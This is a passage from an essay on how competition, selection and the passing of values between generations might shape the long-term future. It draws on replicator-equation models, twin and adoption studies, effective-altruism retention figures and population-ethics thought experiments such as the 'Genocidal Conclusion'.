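Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) is gloomier. He argues that anyone who puts other goods ahead of reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior". Building a useful bridge helps civilisation now, but if it reduces the long-term reproduction of the genes, habits and other traits that led someone to build it, later generations will contain fewer people inclined to build bridges. Hanson expects that, after enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants, because a single abstract goal would guide them better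 in changing environments than the jumble of desires humans have now.

The only escape he could see was to stop evolution or slow it greatly. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, which might slowly decay, and he did not think it was worth it. He later added that there may be stable arrangements in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, though these could be hard to maintain.

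Hanson and Shulman predict much the same behaviour for as long as the race lasts. Shulman's happier civilisation reproduces as fast as it can, then stops when nothing is left to claim. It can safely stop only if it can defend what it holds. If a neighbour could still seize its galaxies, it would have to keep arming for as long as the neighbour did. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025) gave Shulman's argument as the main reason to think the future will be good, but found the historical record ambiguous.

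### The replicator equation

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested Christiano's reasoning with a standard model from evolutionary game theory. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to group i, and let fᵢ be the group's propagation rate, meaning how fast it multiplies through births or conversions. The average rate for the whole population is f̄ = Σ xⱼfⱼ. The replicator equation is then

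dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A group's share of the population rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. Fast-growing groups raise the average as they become a larger part of the population, so a group's share can start to fall even if its own growth rate stays the same.

Crawford first divides people into "aligned longtermists", who care strongly about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, and "shorttermists", who are everyone else. If the first group's rate exceeds the second's by a constant d, the first group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) are multiplied by e^(dt) after t steps. A group that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Setting the rate for everyone else at 1, as Crawford does, gives these results.

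| Advantage in rate | Share after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Steps to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 7% | 46 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% | 23 |
| 50% | 11% | 60% | 99.6% | 9 |

Crawford reports that a group with a 50% advantage reaches 10% after 5 steps and 60% after 10, which is close to what the equation gives. He also says that a group with a 10% advantage reaches 5% within 7 steps, but this is a mistake. The equation gives 2% after 7 steps and 5% only after about 16.5. To reach 5% in 7 steps, the group would need an advantage of about 24%.

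The results also depend on how growth compounds. Crawford describes the advantage as a difference in growth from one step to the next, but his equation compounds it continuously. If the odds are multiplied by 1.5 once per step, the group with the 50% advantage reaches only 7% after 5 steps and 37% after 10. A step can be any length, and Crawford suggests a year or a decade, so ten steps could mean ten years or a century.

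He proves that the aligned group's share approaches 100% if its growth rate is always higher, but this holds only if the advantage doesn't fade too fast. If a 50% advantage halves with every step, perhaps because the easiest converts join first, the group's odds only double, and its share levels off at about 2%. A movement that grows quickly at first may therefore stay small even if it never grows more slowly than the rest of the population.

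### When a fanatical group grows faster

Some people who care strongly about the distant future have values that Christiano would find appalling. Crawford's examples include Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics. He therefore adds a third group for them, which starts at 0.2% of the population with a rate of 1.8. The aligned group starts at 1% with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has a rate of 1.

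Both small groups grow at first. The fanatics overtake the aligned group after about 5.4 steps, when each has 11% of the population. The aligned group peaks at 20% around step 8.4, when the fanatics have half. At that point the average rate reaches 1.5, and the aligned group's share starts to fall although its own rate has not changed. After about 21 steps, its share is back below the 1% it started with.

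The starting shares affect how high the aligned group peaks and when, but not which group wins. If the fanatics started at 0.02%, the aligned group would reach 51% around step 11 and then still dwindle to almost nothing.

Varying growth rates can reverse the result. In another of Crawford's examples, the aligned group starts at 5% of the population and has a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each and take turns having a rate of 2 for one step, with a rate of 0.8 the rest of the time. At every step, one fanatical group grows faster than the aligned group, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over ten steps, and the aligned group ends up with about 95% of the population. This would support Christiano's view if fanatical movements grow in crises and then fade.

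Crawford thinks it implausible that either impartial concern for others or fanaticism would keep a lead permanently. Impartial concern may have a natural appeal that fanaticism lacks, and the people who hold it may be closer to the newest technology. But fanatical movements have spread fast when people were frightened and wanted something to belong to, and they can learn to use technology as well as anyone.

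### Where the growth rates come from

The replicator equation shows that the group with the highest sustained growth rate takes over, whatever it believes, but it gives no evidence about which group that will be. Crawford chose the figures 50%, 10% and 1.8 to illustrate the model, and they were not measured. The fanatics win in one example and lose in the other because he gave them different growth rates.

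Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect patient people to have a higher growth rate than impatient people where growth depends on saving. But it does not establish how much higher, and it does not rank patient altruists against patient fanatics, since both save.

A group's size is also a poor guide to its power. Crawford suggests weighting people by their influence, so that a "share" in the equation means a share of influence. Altruists might gain influence by reasoning carefully and cooperating readily, and fanatics by seizing power ruthlessly and silencing critics. The weighted model includes everything important, but only by putting it all into the propagation rate, which Crawford admits is extremely hard to estimate.

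Crawford also doubts that patient people must have more influence than impatient ones. Someone who cares about the far future and knows how little anyone can foresee may be more hesitant to do anything drastic than someone with short-term goals. His example is Donald Trump, whom he regards as a shorttermist and whose decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had very long-lasting effects.

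The essayist Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had raised related doubts soon after Christiano's post (*The Future of Darwinism*, 2013). He accepted that selection might not wipe out altruism, because some altruists will fight as hard for power as anyone else, but he expected altruism to remain a minority value. Corporations and governments plan shrewdly without looking a million years ahead, and he did not see how looking further would help anyone displace them. He also argued that egoists who expect themselves or their children to live for billions of years would be as patient as any altruist.

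The example of the two groups of investors supports Tomasik. The patient group overtakes people who spend more, but it does not outgrow a company that reinvests just as much in order to grow. Christiano's argument is therefore a better reason to think altruism can survive competition than to think it will win.

### Spreading values or preventing extinction

If like-minded people will not come to dominate on their own, an agent might try to make more of them. In April 2013 Tomasik argued that this is often better than trying to prevent human extinction, and Christiano wrote a reply that June. The Effective Altruism Forum's reading list *Moral advocacy* includes both pieces.

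Let P be the probability that humanity survives to colonise space, and let s be the share of the future that people with the agent's values will control. Score a future run entirely by those people as 1, and one run entirely by others as E. Lightly restated, Tomasik's model gives an expected value of

P[s + (1 − s)E]

Tomasik's example was someone who wants to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Such a person would give most other futures a value close to zero, so E is tiny, and raising s by 5% does as much good as raising P by 5%. Tomasik guessed that an organisation spending millions of dollars would be lucky to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but could plausibly increase the number of supporters of a rare set of values by 1% to 10%.

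The answer depends heavily on E. Suppose that s is 1%, and that the same money could either prevent extinction, raising P by 0.1% of its present value, or spread values, raising s to 1.05%. If E is zero, spreading values does 50 times as much good. If E is 0.1, which matches Christiano's guess that other people's long-term wishes would produce a world ten times worse than his own would, spreading values does about four times as much good. The two are equal when E is about a third, and when E is one half, preventing extinction does twice as much good. Someone who thinks strangers would build a fairly good world should therefore put preventing extinction ahead of spreading their own values.

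The size of the group also matters. If 50 million people out of 500 million already support the agent's values, winning over 50,000 more raises their number by only 0.1%. A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) said that preventing extinction attracts more allies than changing values does, which makes extinction easier to prevent but also means that fewer people are working to change values.

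Christiano replied in *Against moral advocacy* (2013) that changing society's long-term values would not be a particularly desirable goal even if it were possible. Tomasik resisted at first but later came to think that compromise was more valuable than he had realised. He added a note to his essay saying he now disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas.

Ten equally large groups with different values might each have enough money either to raise the chance of survival by 0.1% or to win converts from the others. If they all spend it on converts and are equally persuasive, each group stays the same size and extinction is no less likely. If they all spend it on survival, the chance rises by about 1%. Each group may still do better by recruiting, whatever the others do. Tomasik made an exception for arguments that help people discover what they already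 care about, which he thought everyone should welcome.

### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition can also produce a world that none of the competitors wanted. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though probably few would have chosen it.

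An agent's allies might therefore lose their influence, or their values, without anyone trying to defeat them. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give a competitive advantage. Separate powers could agree to ban them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors, as remote islanders did before other people had ships that could reach them. Shulman's civilisation would be similarly safe once the expansion of the universe had cut it off from its rivals.

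If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives a world government a 30% chance, coordination a 40% chance without one, and defensive advantage a 50% chance without either gets 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Bringing the figure below 1% would take a probability of about 79% for each condition. The formula adds no evidence of its own, but it shows how confident someone has to be to dismiss the possibility.

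It gives only a lower bound because a world government might fail to use its power or might not last. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a small part of the time life on Earth has left. Assadi also warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no rival left to compare it with, so an agent would want to know a lot about its values before helping to create it.

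Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which seems to put them at a disadvantage, yet they prosper. But technology has been changing so fast that selection has had little time to eliminate customs that do badly at any one stage. If technology eventually stops changing, selection will have plenty of time to eliminate them.

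### Agreement and trade

Selection between values would matter less if everyone came to share the same ones. Assadi gives some reasons to hope for this. For example, socialists and conservatives may disagree mainly about facts that better social science could settle.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, is more doubtful. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because both are useful for many purposes. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values blissful experience and someone who values satisfied preferences will want increasingly different things. More time to reflect could drive them further apart, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions get further apart the longer they walk.

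Forethought accepts that patient people may slowly gain wealth and numbers, but adds that their values may be selfish or misguided. These gains may also come too late. In the investor example, the patient group still has less than 2% of the wealth after twenty years. If the decisive choices are made by then, its eventual 78% share won't affect them.

Through trade, a group can get more of what it values without winning others over or growing faster than them, because each side can take what it values most. A majority content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way could leave the other reachable galaxies to a minority that wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. Forethought's rough guess is that, because most people's wants have a limit, a group that makes up 1% of the population might be about 10% of those who always want more. If the people with limited wants are easily satisfied,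 the group could end up with ten times its original share.

Two people who each want the universe to worship a different god have similar values, at least on the surface, but they have as little to trade as two sides who value every acre alike. Either might do better trading with someone who cares mainly about the environment. So although close agreement is useful in an ally, someone with similar but different values can be a poor trading partner. Some goods can satisfy both sides at once, though. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings that have both.

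Forethought also lists ways trade could fail. A majority could ban what a minority most values, or a few people could hold so much power that nobody with the right values had anything to trade. Threats might be worse. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does, and carrying out even a small fraction of such threats could destroy much of the value of the future.

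A bargain also has to hold when the parties' relative strength changes. In Crawford's example with the fanatics, the aligned group would have 20% of the population behind it if it negotiated at step 8, but only about 1% at step 20. It should settle early if it expects the fanatics to overtake it, provided that the agreement will still bind them when they are stronger. Assadi suggests that each party could deposit money that it would lose by breaking its word, or that rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, though each would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design.

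If hardly anyone else's values will ever match the agent's own, it may seem that the agent should seek as much power as possible. Forethought compares this case with one in which many people would converge on good values under the right conditions. If nobody's values converge, a person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold raises the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if that person controlled everything. In the second case, a future in which humanity survives is already worth 10% of the best possible one, so someone could add as much value by raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand.

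Forethought thinks that a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that, so it recommends acting mainly as if the second case were true. The comparison uses guessed figures and assumes that the second case is reasonably likely. The result would be different for someone who could multiply their power a millionfold.

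## How faithfully people pass on and keep their values

The small group with large families in the earlier example had to keep more than two-thirds of its children to gain ground. Only some real groups keep that many. In 2014, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 35,000 American adults and found that 80% of those raised as Hindus still called themselves Hindu. The figure was 64% for Mormons, 59% for Catholics and 34% for Jehovah's Witnesses.

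A religious or political label is only a rough guide to a person's values. A woman who calls herself a Catholic may disagree with her Catholic parents about war and abortion, and someone who has left the church may keep most of what it taught her. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi compared 1,669 American high-school students with their parents. The correlation between their views was 0.47 for party preference (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match), but only 0.13 for letting an elected Communist take office and 0.05 for letting people make speeches against religion. Children seem to pick up their parents' party more readily than their parents' principles. An ally who shares only a consequentialist's party may therefore be of little use to them once the party's policies change.

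Parents and children show a similarly weak resemblance in their basic personal values. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Everyone read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do, and rated how similar they were to each person. The answers gave scores for eight values, including benevolence, power and security. Correlations between parent and child ranged from about zero to 0.23 and averaged about 0.12. At that average, if a mother is in the top half of the sample for some value, her child has roughly a 54% chance of being in the top half too, compared with 50% for a stranger's child.

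These children were young, and the evidence conflicts on whether people become more like their parents as they grow up. Still, the figures fit Christiano's remark that humans copy their values badly.

### Genes, upbringing and the surrounding culture

Even a weak resemblance between parents' and children's values may come from shared genes rather than teaching. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins agree more closely about a value, genes probably influence it. For benevolence, the correlation in the German study was 0.50 between identical twins and 0.17 between fraternal twins of the same sex.

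Including the twins' parents makes it possible to estimate how much upbringing contributes beyond genes. For self-direction, the wish to think and choose for oneself, Kandler and colleagues attributed 39% of the differences between children to genes. A parent and child share half their genes, so genes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.20. The actual correlations were between 0.13 and 0.23, which leaves little room for an effect of upbringing. Across all eight values, genetic differences accounted for an average of 26% of the variation, parental influences that made both twins alike for 1%, and other experiences the twins shared, perhaps including their friends, for 7%. Most of the rest came from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

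A like-minded partner would help a parent pass on their values, but only a little. Correlations between mothers and fathers in the study ranged from 0.02 to 0.25. In the model, a correlation of 0.25 between the parents raises the genetic resemblance between parent and child by a quarter, for example from 0.12 to 0.15.

Heritability is the share of the differences within a particular population that genetic differences account for, so a figure of 26% does not mean that a quarter of a child's kindness comes from genes. If every parent taught kindness equally well, the teaching would explain none of the differences between children, yet it might make them all kinder. Kandler and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the average scores, since both parents and children rated benevolence highly and put power last.

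Parents may also contribute to part of what the model counts as genetic. They may treat a gentle child more gently, which makes the child gentler still. And if one twin embraces a father's sermons while the other rebels against them, the father has influenced both, but the model counts his influence as experience the twins did not share. The 1% therefore measures only how much parents made their twins alike, not all of their influence on them.

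The balance between genes and upbringing also changes with age. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (2005), Laura Koenig and colleagues asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the differences in youth and 44% in adulthood, while the environment the twins shared accounted for 56% in youth and 18% in adulthood. The figures for youth depend on the men's memories, but they suggest that a family's influence on a boy's religiousness weakens as he grows up.

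Adoption provides another test, because adopted children live with their parents but are no closer to them genetically than strangers are. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families* (2021), by Emily Willoughby and colleagues, covered 394 families whose children had reached their thirties. It found that parents had influenced most of the seven attitudes measured both through genes and in other ways. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and the home mattered most for egalitarianism and general political orientation. Upbringing can therefore have a lasting effect on some of the attitudes that an agent looking for successors would care about, even though the German twins showed hardly any effect.

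Parents and children may also agree because, as *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures* points out, a society's mainstream opinions make even unrelated people in it resemble one another. Researchers can allow for this by comparing real parent-child pairs with pairs made by randomly matching parents with other people's children. A study of 1,055 Chinese parents and their children did this and found that the real pairs were significantly more alike, according to Omnicuris, a website for healthcare professionals.

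The rarer an agent's aim, the less the agent can rely on the usual rate at which families pass on their values. Parents who want their daughter to be honest can expect support from her teachers and neighbours. If they want her to devote herself to reducing the suffering of wild insects, they will probably have to manage alone, and the neighbours' opinions may influence her more than theirs do.

### What parents set out to teach

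Parents may not want their children to share all their values. *Personal and Family Sources of Parents’ Socialization Values* reports a survey of 325 Italian families that measured parents' own values separately from the values they want their teenage children to adopt. Fathers placed more weight than mothers did on raising children to be open to change and to pursue their own success. If a cautious father wants a bold son and raises one, he has succeeded, but it can look like a failure when researchers compare the father's values with the son's.

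Doering, Makarova and colleagues (2017), in *Parent-child value similarity in families with young children*, proposed that children's values should be closer to their parents' when the parents want them to care for others rather than to seek power. But even a strong association between parents' goals and this similarity would not show that trying to pass on a value works. Parents who want kind children may also pass on genes that favour kindness, or live among kind neighbours, and some may have formed the goal because their child was already kind.

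To measure the effect of deliberately teaching children a particular aim, researchers would have to ask randomly chosen families to do it and then wait twenty or thirty years. Studies of ordinary families are also weak evidence about parents who make an exceptional effort. James Mill educated his son John Stuart Mill from early childhood to carry on the work of Bentham and the utilitarians. The son became the most famous utilitarian of his century, but he had a breakdown at twenty and later revised the doctrine considerably. We can't tell from one case how often such an education succeeds, particularly as people seldom write about the failures.

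### Adults who leave a cause

An adult who already shares the aim may not keep it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Its members worry about "value drift", by which they usually mean becoming less altruistic over time. Several have informally counted how many people stayed involved, using lists of acquaintances, an old guest list and survey totals.

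| Group | People | Period | What counted as leaving | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances giving about half their income, or a similar effort | 16 | 5 years | Falling well below that level | 44% |
| Acquaintances giving about a tenth, or a similar effort | 22 | 5 years | Falling well below that level | 64% |
| Guests at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | Doing less than the equivalent of keeping a pledge to give a tenth | 14% |
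| People who answered a 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | Inferred from how many early members answered in 2018 | About 40% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. About three-quarters of the people who stopped giving half their income still gave about a tenth, so only about two of the 16 gave up altogether. Commitment also matters, as only one of the 24 speakers at the retreat left, compared with 20% of the other guests. The survey figure is the least direct, because people can stop answering surveys and still care about the poor.

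Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, has better records. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of pledgers recorded donations in their first year, but only about 30% did so five years after they started. The evaluation models the share who record a donation t years after pledging as

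28% + 31% × 0.52ᵗ

This comes to 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five, and then hardly changes, so a supporter who has lasted five years is a much safer ally than a new one. Those who keep recording donations give about as much as before. Pledgers don't have to record what they give, so some may be donating without recording it, but surveys of those with no records found little sign that most of them were.

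People can also stop acting on a value without losing it. In *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members, most of whom reported no significant drift. Those who did report it often blamed burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. Competing values involve a change in what someone wants, but a burnt-out member may rank outcomes just as she did before. An agent she was helping loses that help either way, though a burnt-out member might resume it after a rest. The volunteers were more involved than the average member and so less likely to have drifted, according to *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, another account of the same research.

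### Raising a supporter or persuading one

Some effective altruists have wondered whether they should have children to add altruists to the world. Tomasik, in *The Cost of Kids*, put the cost of a child in the United States at about $300,000 in 2012. This includes about $150,000 for living expenses, $60,000 for college and $100,000 for the parents' time, all discounted to the present. He accepted that a child might grow up to share the parents' ideals, but he would not count on it. If genes matter most, he argued, altruists should donate sperm or eggs and let others raise the children. If upbringing matters more, they could inspire some of the billions of other people's children, a minority of whom will be more receptive than their own would be.

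One can test this with a rough calculation of the cost of a lasting supporter.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising a child | $300,000 | Tomasik |
| Chance that the child adopts the aim | 50% | Assumption |
| Delay before the child can help | 25 years | Assumption |
| Discount for each year of delay | 3.5% | Whitfield |
| Cost of each new pledger | $2,900 | Total spending of $3.93 million divided by 1,347 net new pledges, both from Whitfield |
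| Pledgers still giving after five years | 30% | Whitfield |
| Share of giving that would not have happened anyway | 33% | Whitfield |

Persuading an adult who stays a supporter and would not have given otherwise costs $2,900 ÷ (0.30 × 0.33), or about $29,000. With discounting, a supporter who starts in 25 years is worth 0.42 of one who starts today, so raising a child who adopts the aim costs $300,000 ÷ (0.50 × 0.42), or about $1.4 million, almost fifty times as much as persuading an adult.

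The expense of raising a child decides the comparison, rather than how reliably children adopt the aim or adults keep it. Even if every child adopted the aim, a supporter would still cost about $700,000. Removing the discount for delay as well would lower this to $300,000, which is ten times the cost of a persuaded adult. The retention rate of adults would have to fall from 30% to well under 1% to close the gap under the original assumptions.

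The cost of persuading someone to pledge is an average, and it has been rising. Whitfield warns that the next pledge will probably cost more than the last, and the organisation's spending per pledge rose from about $600 in 2020–2022 to about $2,900 in 2023–2024, partly because of one-off costs. But at a 50% chance of success with the child, a new pledger would have to cost about $140,000 before the two methods were equal. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of supporter do the same amount of good. A child who devoted her life to the cause might do far more than someone who gives a tenth of his income, but an occasional adult recruit might too.

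Another kind of persuasion gives a similar answer. In the discussion of *Why do so few EAs and Rationalists have children?* (Griffes 2021), one participant estimated that running a university group for five to ten hours a week could produce at least one fairly dedicated altruist a year. At Tomasik's rate of $30 an hour, ten hours a week comes to $15,600 a year. If only 30% of these recruits last, that is about $52,000 for each one who does.

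The answer changes for people who want children anyway. They spend the $300,000 on something they value for its own sake, and might otherwise have spent much of it on themselves, so only the extra effort of teaching the aim counts as a cost to the cause. If this teaching took 100 hours, worth $3,000, it would be as good a use of time as persuading adults provided it raised the chance that the child adopts the aim by about 24 percentage points. The answer for these parents therefore depends on how much deliberate teaching raises that chance, which the correlational studies do not show.

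*OK to Have Kids?* (2013) reports a harsher argument, by Stuart Rachels, that having children is immoral because the money would do far more good as famine relief. Whether parents may treat the expense as a private matter depends partly on how important having children is. Meijers (2020) argues in *The Value in Procreation* that we can't settle such conflicts without explaining what makes having children valuable, since otherwise it might deserve no more protection than mountaineering or sailing a catamaran. He also considers the idea that people extend themselves through their children. He thinks this value is really either the importance of future generations in general or the value of being a parent. If so, wanting one's values carried on gives no special reason to have the child oneself.

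A movement that neglects children may still run into trouble later. Griffes compared effective altruism to the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that had dwindled to two elderly members. Another participant answered that the sect had lasted since 1770, much longer than many communes that produced plenty of babies. A group keeps its size if

fr + k ≥ 1

where f is the number of children per member (half the number per couple), r is the share of those children who keep the aim, and k is the number of lasting converts each member makes in a lifetime. If couples have one child on average and half of the children keep the aim, fr is 0.25, so each member has to make 0.75 of a convert. Without children, each must make one. That is a modest target while plenty of sympathetic strangers remain, and a hard one when they run out.

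### Creating a child for a purpose

According to one participant in that discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, also thought that raising altruistic children was unlikely to be as cost-effective as persuading adults. He seemed uncomfortable with raising children as effective altruists at all. Many people would share his discomfort, and some would say that parents wrong a child by creating her as a means to their own ends. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and parents who have a child to supply their cause with another worker seem clearly to treat her that way.

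The usual reply is that parents can want a child partly as a means to something else without treating the child merely as a means. People have children for several reasons at once, and few of us think a farmer wrongs his son by hoping he will take over the farm. Parents sometimes conceive a child whose donated cells could save an older brother or sister, and they can love the younger child just as much. Couples who hope their child will share their altruism may also want someone to love and look after, whatever she comes to believe.

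If parents have a child to advance a cause, we can test their motives by asking what they would do if she rejected it. Parents who would lose interest in her have treated her merely as a means, while those who would be disappointed but go on loving and supporting her have not. The danger is serious because she may well grow up to want something else. The wrong lies more in how they treat her than in the decision to have her, because nobody existed to be wronged when they made it. Meijers writes that having a child arguably wrongs her if her life will not be worth living or if she will be severely disadvantaged. Neither condition depends on why her parents wanted her, though growing up with parents who see her as a failed recruit to their cause might come close to meeting the second.

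Even loving parents can go too far in teaching the aim. A six-year-old depends on her parents for food and has heard no one else's opinion, so she can't walk away from their teaching as an adult could walk out of a speech about famine relief. If they hide the arguments against their cause, or make their affection depend on her agreement, they take away some of her ability to choose her own life. They may also fail to gain a lasting ally, because a daughter who could never disagree at home may do so as soon as she leaves.

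## Comparing worlds with and without moral beings

Parents who have a child only to help their cause value her for what she will achieve. The terminal claim is that her existence is also good in itself, even if she achieves nothing, provided that she is a moral being with a worthwhile life. Counting what moral people accomplish can't test this claim, so philosophers and forum writers imagine two worlds, one with moral beings and one without, and ask which is better.

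On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed the axiom that morality should exist, meaning that "there should exist creatures who know what is moral, and who act on that". He thought the axiom had very strong intuitive support whatever one's concept of morality. He used it to test moral theories, arguing that we should reject any theory that implies moral creatures should, in ordinary circumstances, exterminate themselves and leave only immoral creatures or no creatures at all.

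The 2013 post proposes a stronger axiom than Hanson's. It holds that a world with moral beings is always better than one without them, provided everyone in the first world, moral or not, has a life worth living. Hanson's version is limited to ordinary circumstances, and a theory fails his test only if it tells moral creatures to wipe themselves out. The stronger version covers every possible pair of such worlds and lets the existence of moral beings outweigh any amount of happiness. An objection to it may therefore not apply to Hanson's version.

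### The Genocidal Conclusion

*Population Ethics* explains that utilitarians agree we should promote the sum of people's well-being when the number of people stays the same. Total utilitarians, the post's target, apply the same rule when the number can change. For them, creating someone with a life worth living is an improvement, other things being equal.

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that this leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that however good the lives of ten billion people are, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. One route to this conclusion is the mere addition paradox. We start with a happy population and add some people whose lives are worth living but less good. This harms nobody, so it doesn't seem to make the world worse. We then give everyone the same well-being, slightly above the new average, which seems to be an improvement.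 If we repeat these steps enough times, the population is enormous and everyone's life is barely worth living. In a variant, the benign addition paradox, adding the new people also makes the existing people slightly better off.

The post's author kept these steps but made the newcomers indifferent or hostile to morality. To see the pattern in one large round, suppose a thousand people each have a well-being of 100 and the newcomers are a million mice.

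| Stage | People | Mice | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 at 100 | None | 100,000 |
| Addition | 1,000 at 101 | 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 |
| Redistribution | 1,000 at 1.1 | 1,000,000 at 1.1 | 1,101,100 |
| Asteroid | None | 1,000,000 at 1.1 | 1,100,000 |

At the last stage, an asteroid is about to destroy either the people or the mice, and there is time to save only one group. Since each individual now has the same well-being, a total utilitarian saves the mice, who are the larger group. No moral beings are left, but total well-being is eleven times what it was at the start. The author called this the Genocidal Conclusion. If total utilitarianism is true, moral creatures ought in many situations to exterminate themselves, or give up most of their happiness and future numbers, for the sake of immoral ones.

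The author also told the story with two other sets of newcomers. One set was paperclip maximisers, each wanting paperclips of a slightly different size, colour and material, so that none gained from another's work. The other was human sociopaths, with the added assumption that something stopped them from harming anyone, so that we can't object to them because of what they would do to others.

The author thought the mistake was in the addition step. Redistribution seemed acceptable, because most people think humans should give up something to keep animals, or even sociopaths, from suffering. But people don't behave as if every extra life worth living improved the world. Couples who can't look after another child properly usually don't have one, even though a neglected child may well grow up to have a worthwhile life. One reader found this evidence weak, because couples may be selfish or badly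 informed, may worry about the harm neglected children do to others, or may think they can do more good in other ways.

The stronger axiom doesn't identify which step to reject. It rules out only the last stage, because all the earlier ones include moral beings. It is consistent with the view that a thousand barely contented people among a million mice might be an improvement on a thousand very happy people. It also permits a world with one moral being and a billion mice, and it doesn't settle whether more moral beings are better than some. The paradox returns even when all the newcomers are moral beings. The same reader imagined people who have 10 units of love, health, happiness and every other good thing. If we raise them to 11, add as many newcomers with 2 units of each, and then bring everyone to 9, the original people end up with less than they started with, and the steps can be repeated.

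Some of our horror at the Genocidal Conclusion may be a reaction to the deaths it involves. To set that reaction aside, the author imagined a disaster that will kill everyone on Earth whatever we do. Afterwards, either a species with humanlike values will evolve or one with very different values. Nobody alive today gains from the choice between them or dies because of it. The author would choose the humanlike species even if its total well-being were lower, as long as it was positive, and would accept a small sacrifice before the disaster to bring this about. A reader who would make the same choice thought it showed only what the two of them cared about.

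### Resources, and comparisons between minds

A total utilitarian can accept every figure in the table and still deny that we should replace anybody. One reader pointed out that a higher total in an imagined world doesn't make replacement a good use of resources. That depends on whether people or mice would get more well-being from the same amount of food, land or money. The reader guessed that one human was worth about 100,000 mice, and doubted that mice could produce as much well-being from the same resources.

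Suppose the guess applies to a day of life, so that a human day is worth 100,000 mouse days, and that one person's food would feed about 200 mice. Giving the food to mice would then produce only 0.2% as much well-being. Supporting mice would do more good only if each person used more resources than 100,000 mice, or 500 times the person's own food. But if a human day were worth only 100 mouse days, feeding the mice would do twice as much good. The author thought there was good reason to expect that supporting mice would do more good, since pleasing them takes far fewer resources.

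The author also argued that utilitarians can't avoid the problem by valuing human satisfactions far above a mouse's pleasure, because people could then inflict great harm on animals for small gains of their own, which few utilitarians would accept. This is only partly right, because a person's day may contain far more well-being than a mouse's, thanks to friendship, work and music, while an hour of equally intense pain is equally bad for both. Utilitarians could therefore value a day of human life far above a day of a mouse's life without giving the mouse's pain less weight.

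The point about resources is a good defence against Hanson's test, which concerns ordinary circumstances, but not against the stronger axiom. A total utilitarian must still rank the mouse world above the human one whenever the mouse world has the higher total. The reader who made the point accepted this, and did not find it very embarrassing that utilitarians have to sacrifice moral agents in toy scenarios.

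Totals are also hard to calculate, because adding a mouse's well-being to a person's requires a common zero and a common unit. The author proposed setting zero where a life is only just worth living. For a person, this might mean that good and bad experiences balance, and for a paperclip maximiser, that its existence makes no difference to the number of paperclips. Another reader answered that this sets the zero but leaves the unit undefined. If one extra paperclip counts as 1, a million maximisers with one extra paperclip each have a total of a million. If it counts as 0.0001, they have a total of 100. And if paperclip maximisers have no well-being at all, as the reader suspected, creating them adds nothing that a total utilitarian would count, and this version of the argument fails.

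Mice are easier to compare with people, and sociopaths are easiest, since they presumably enjoy food and jokes much as other people do. But the author's verdict is least obvious for sociopaths. If the asteroid will kill either a thousand ordinary people or a million people who have no conscience but will never hurt anyone, it is hard to be confident that we should save the thousand. The mouse world, by contrast, has no art, friendship or curiosity. The author mentioned losses of this kind when explaining what was wrong with that world, so much of our dislike of it may have little to do with morality.

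### Moore's method and Ross's two worlds

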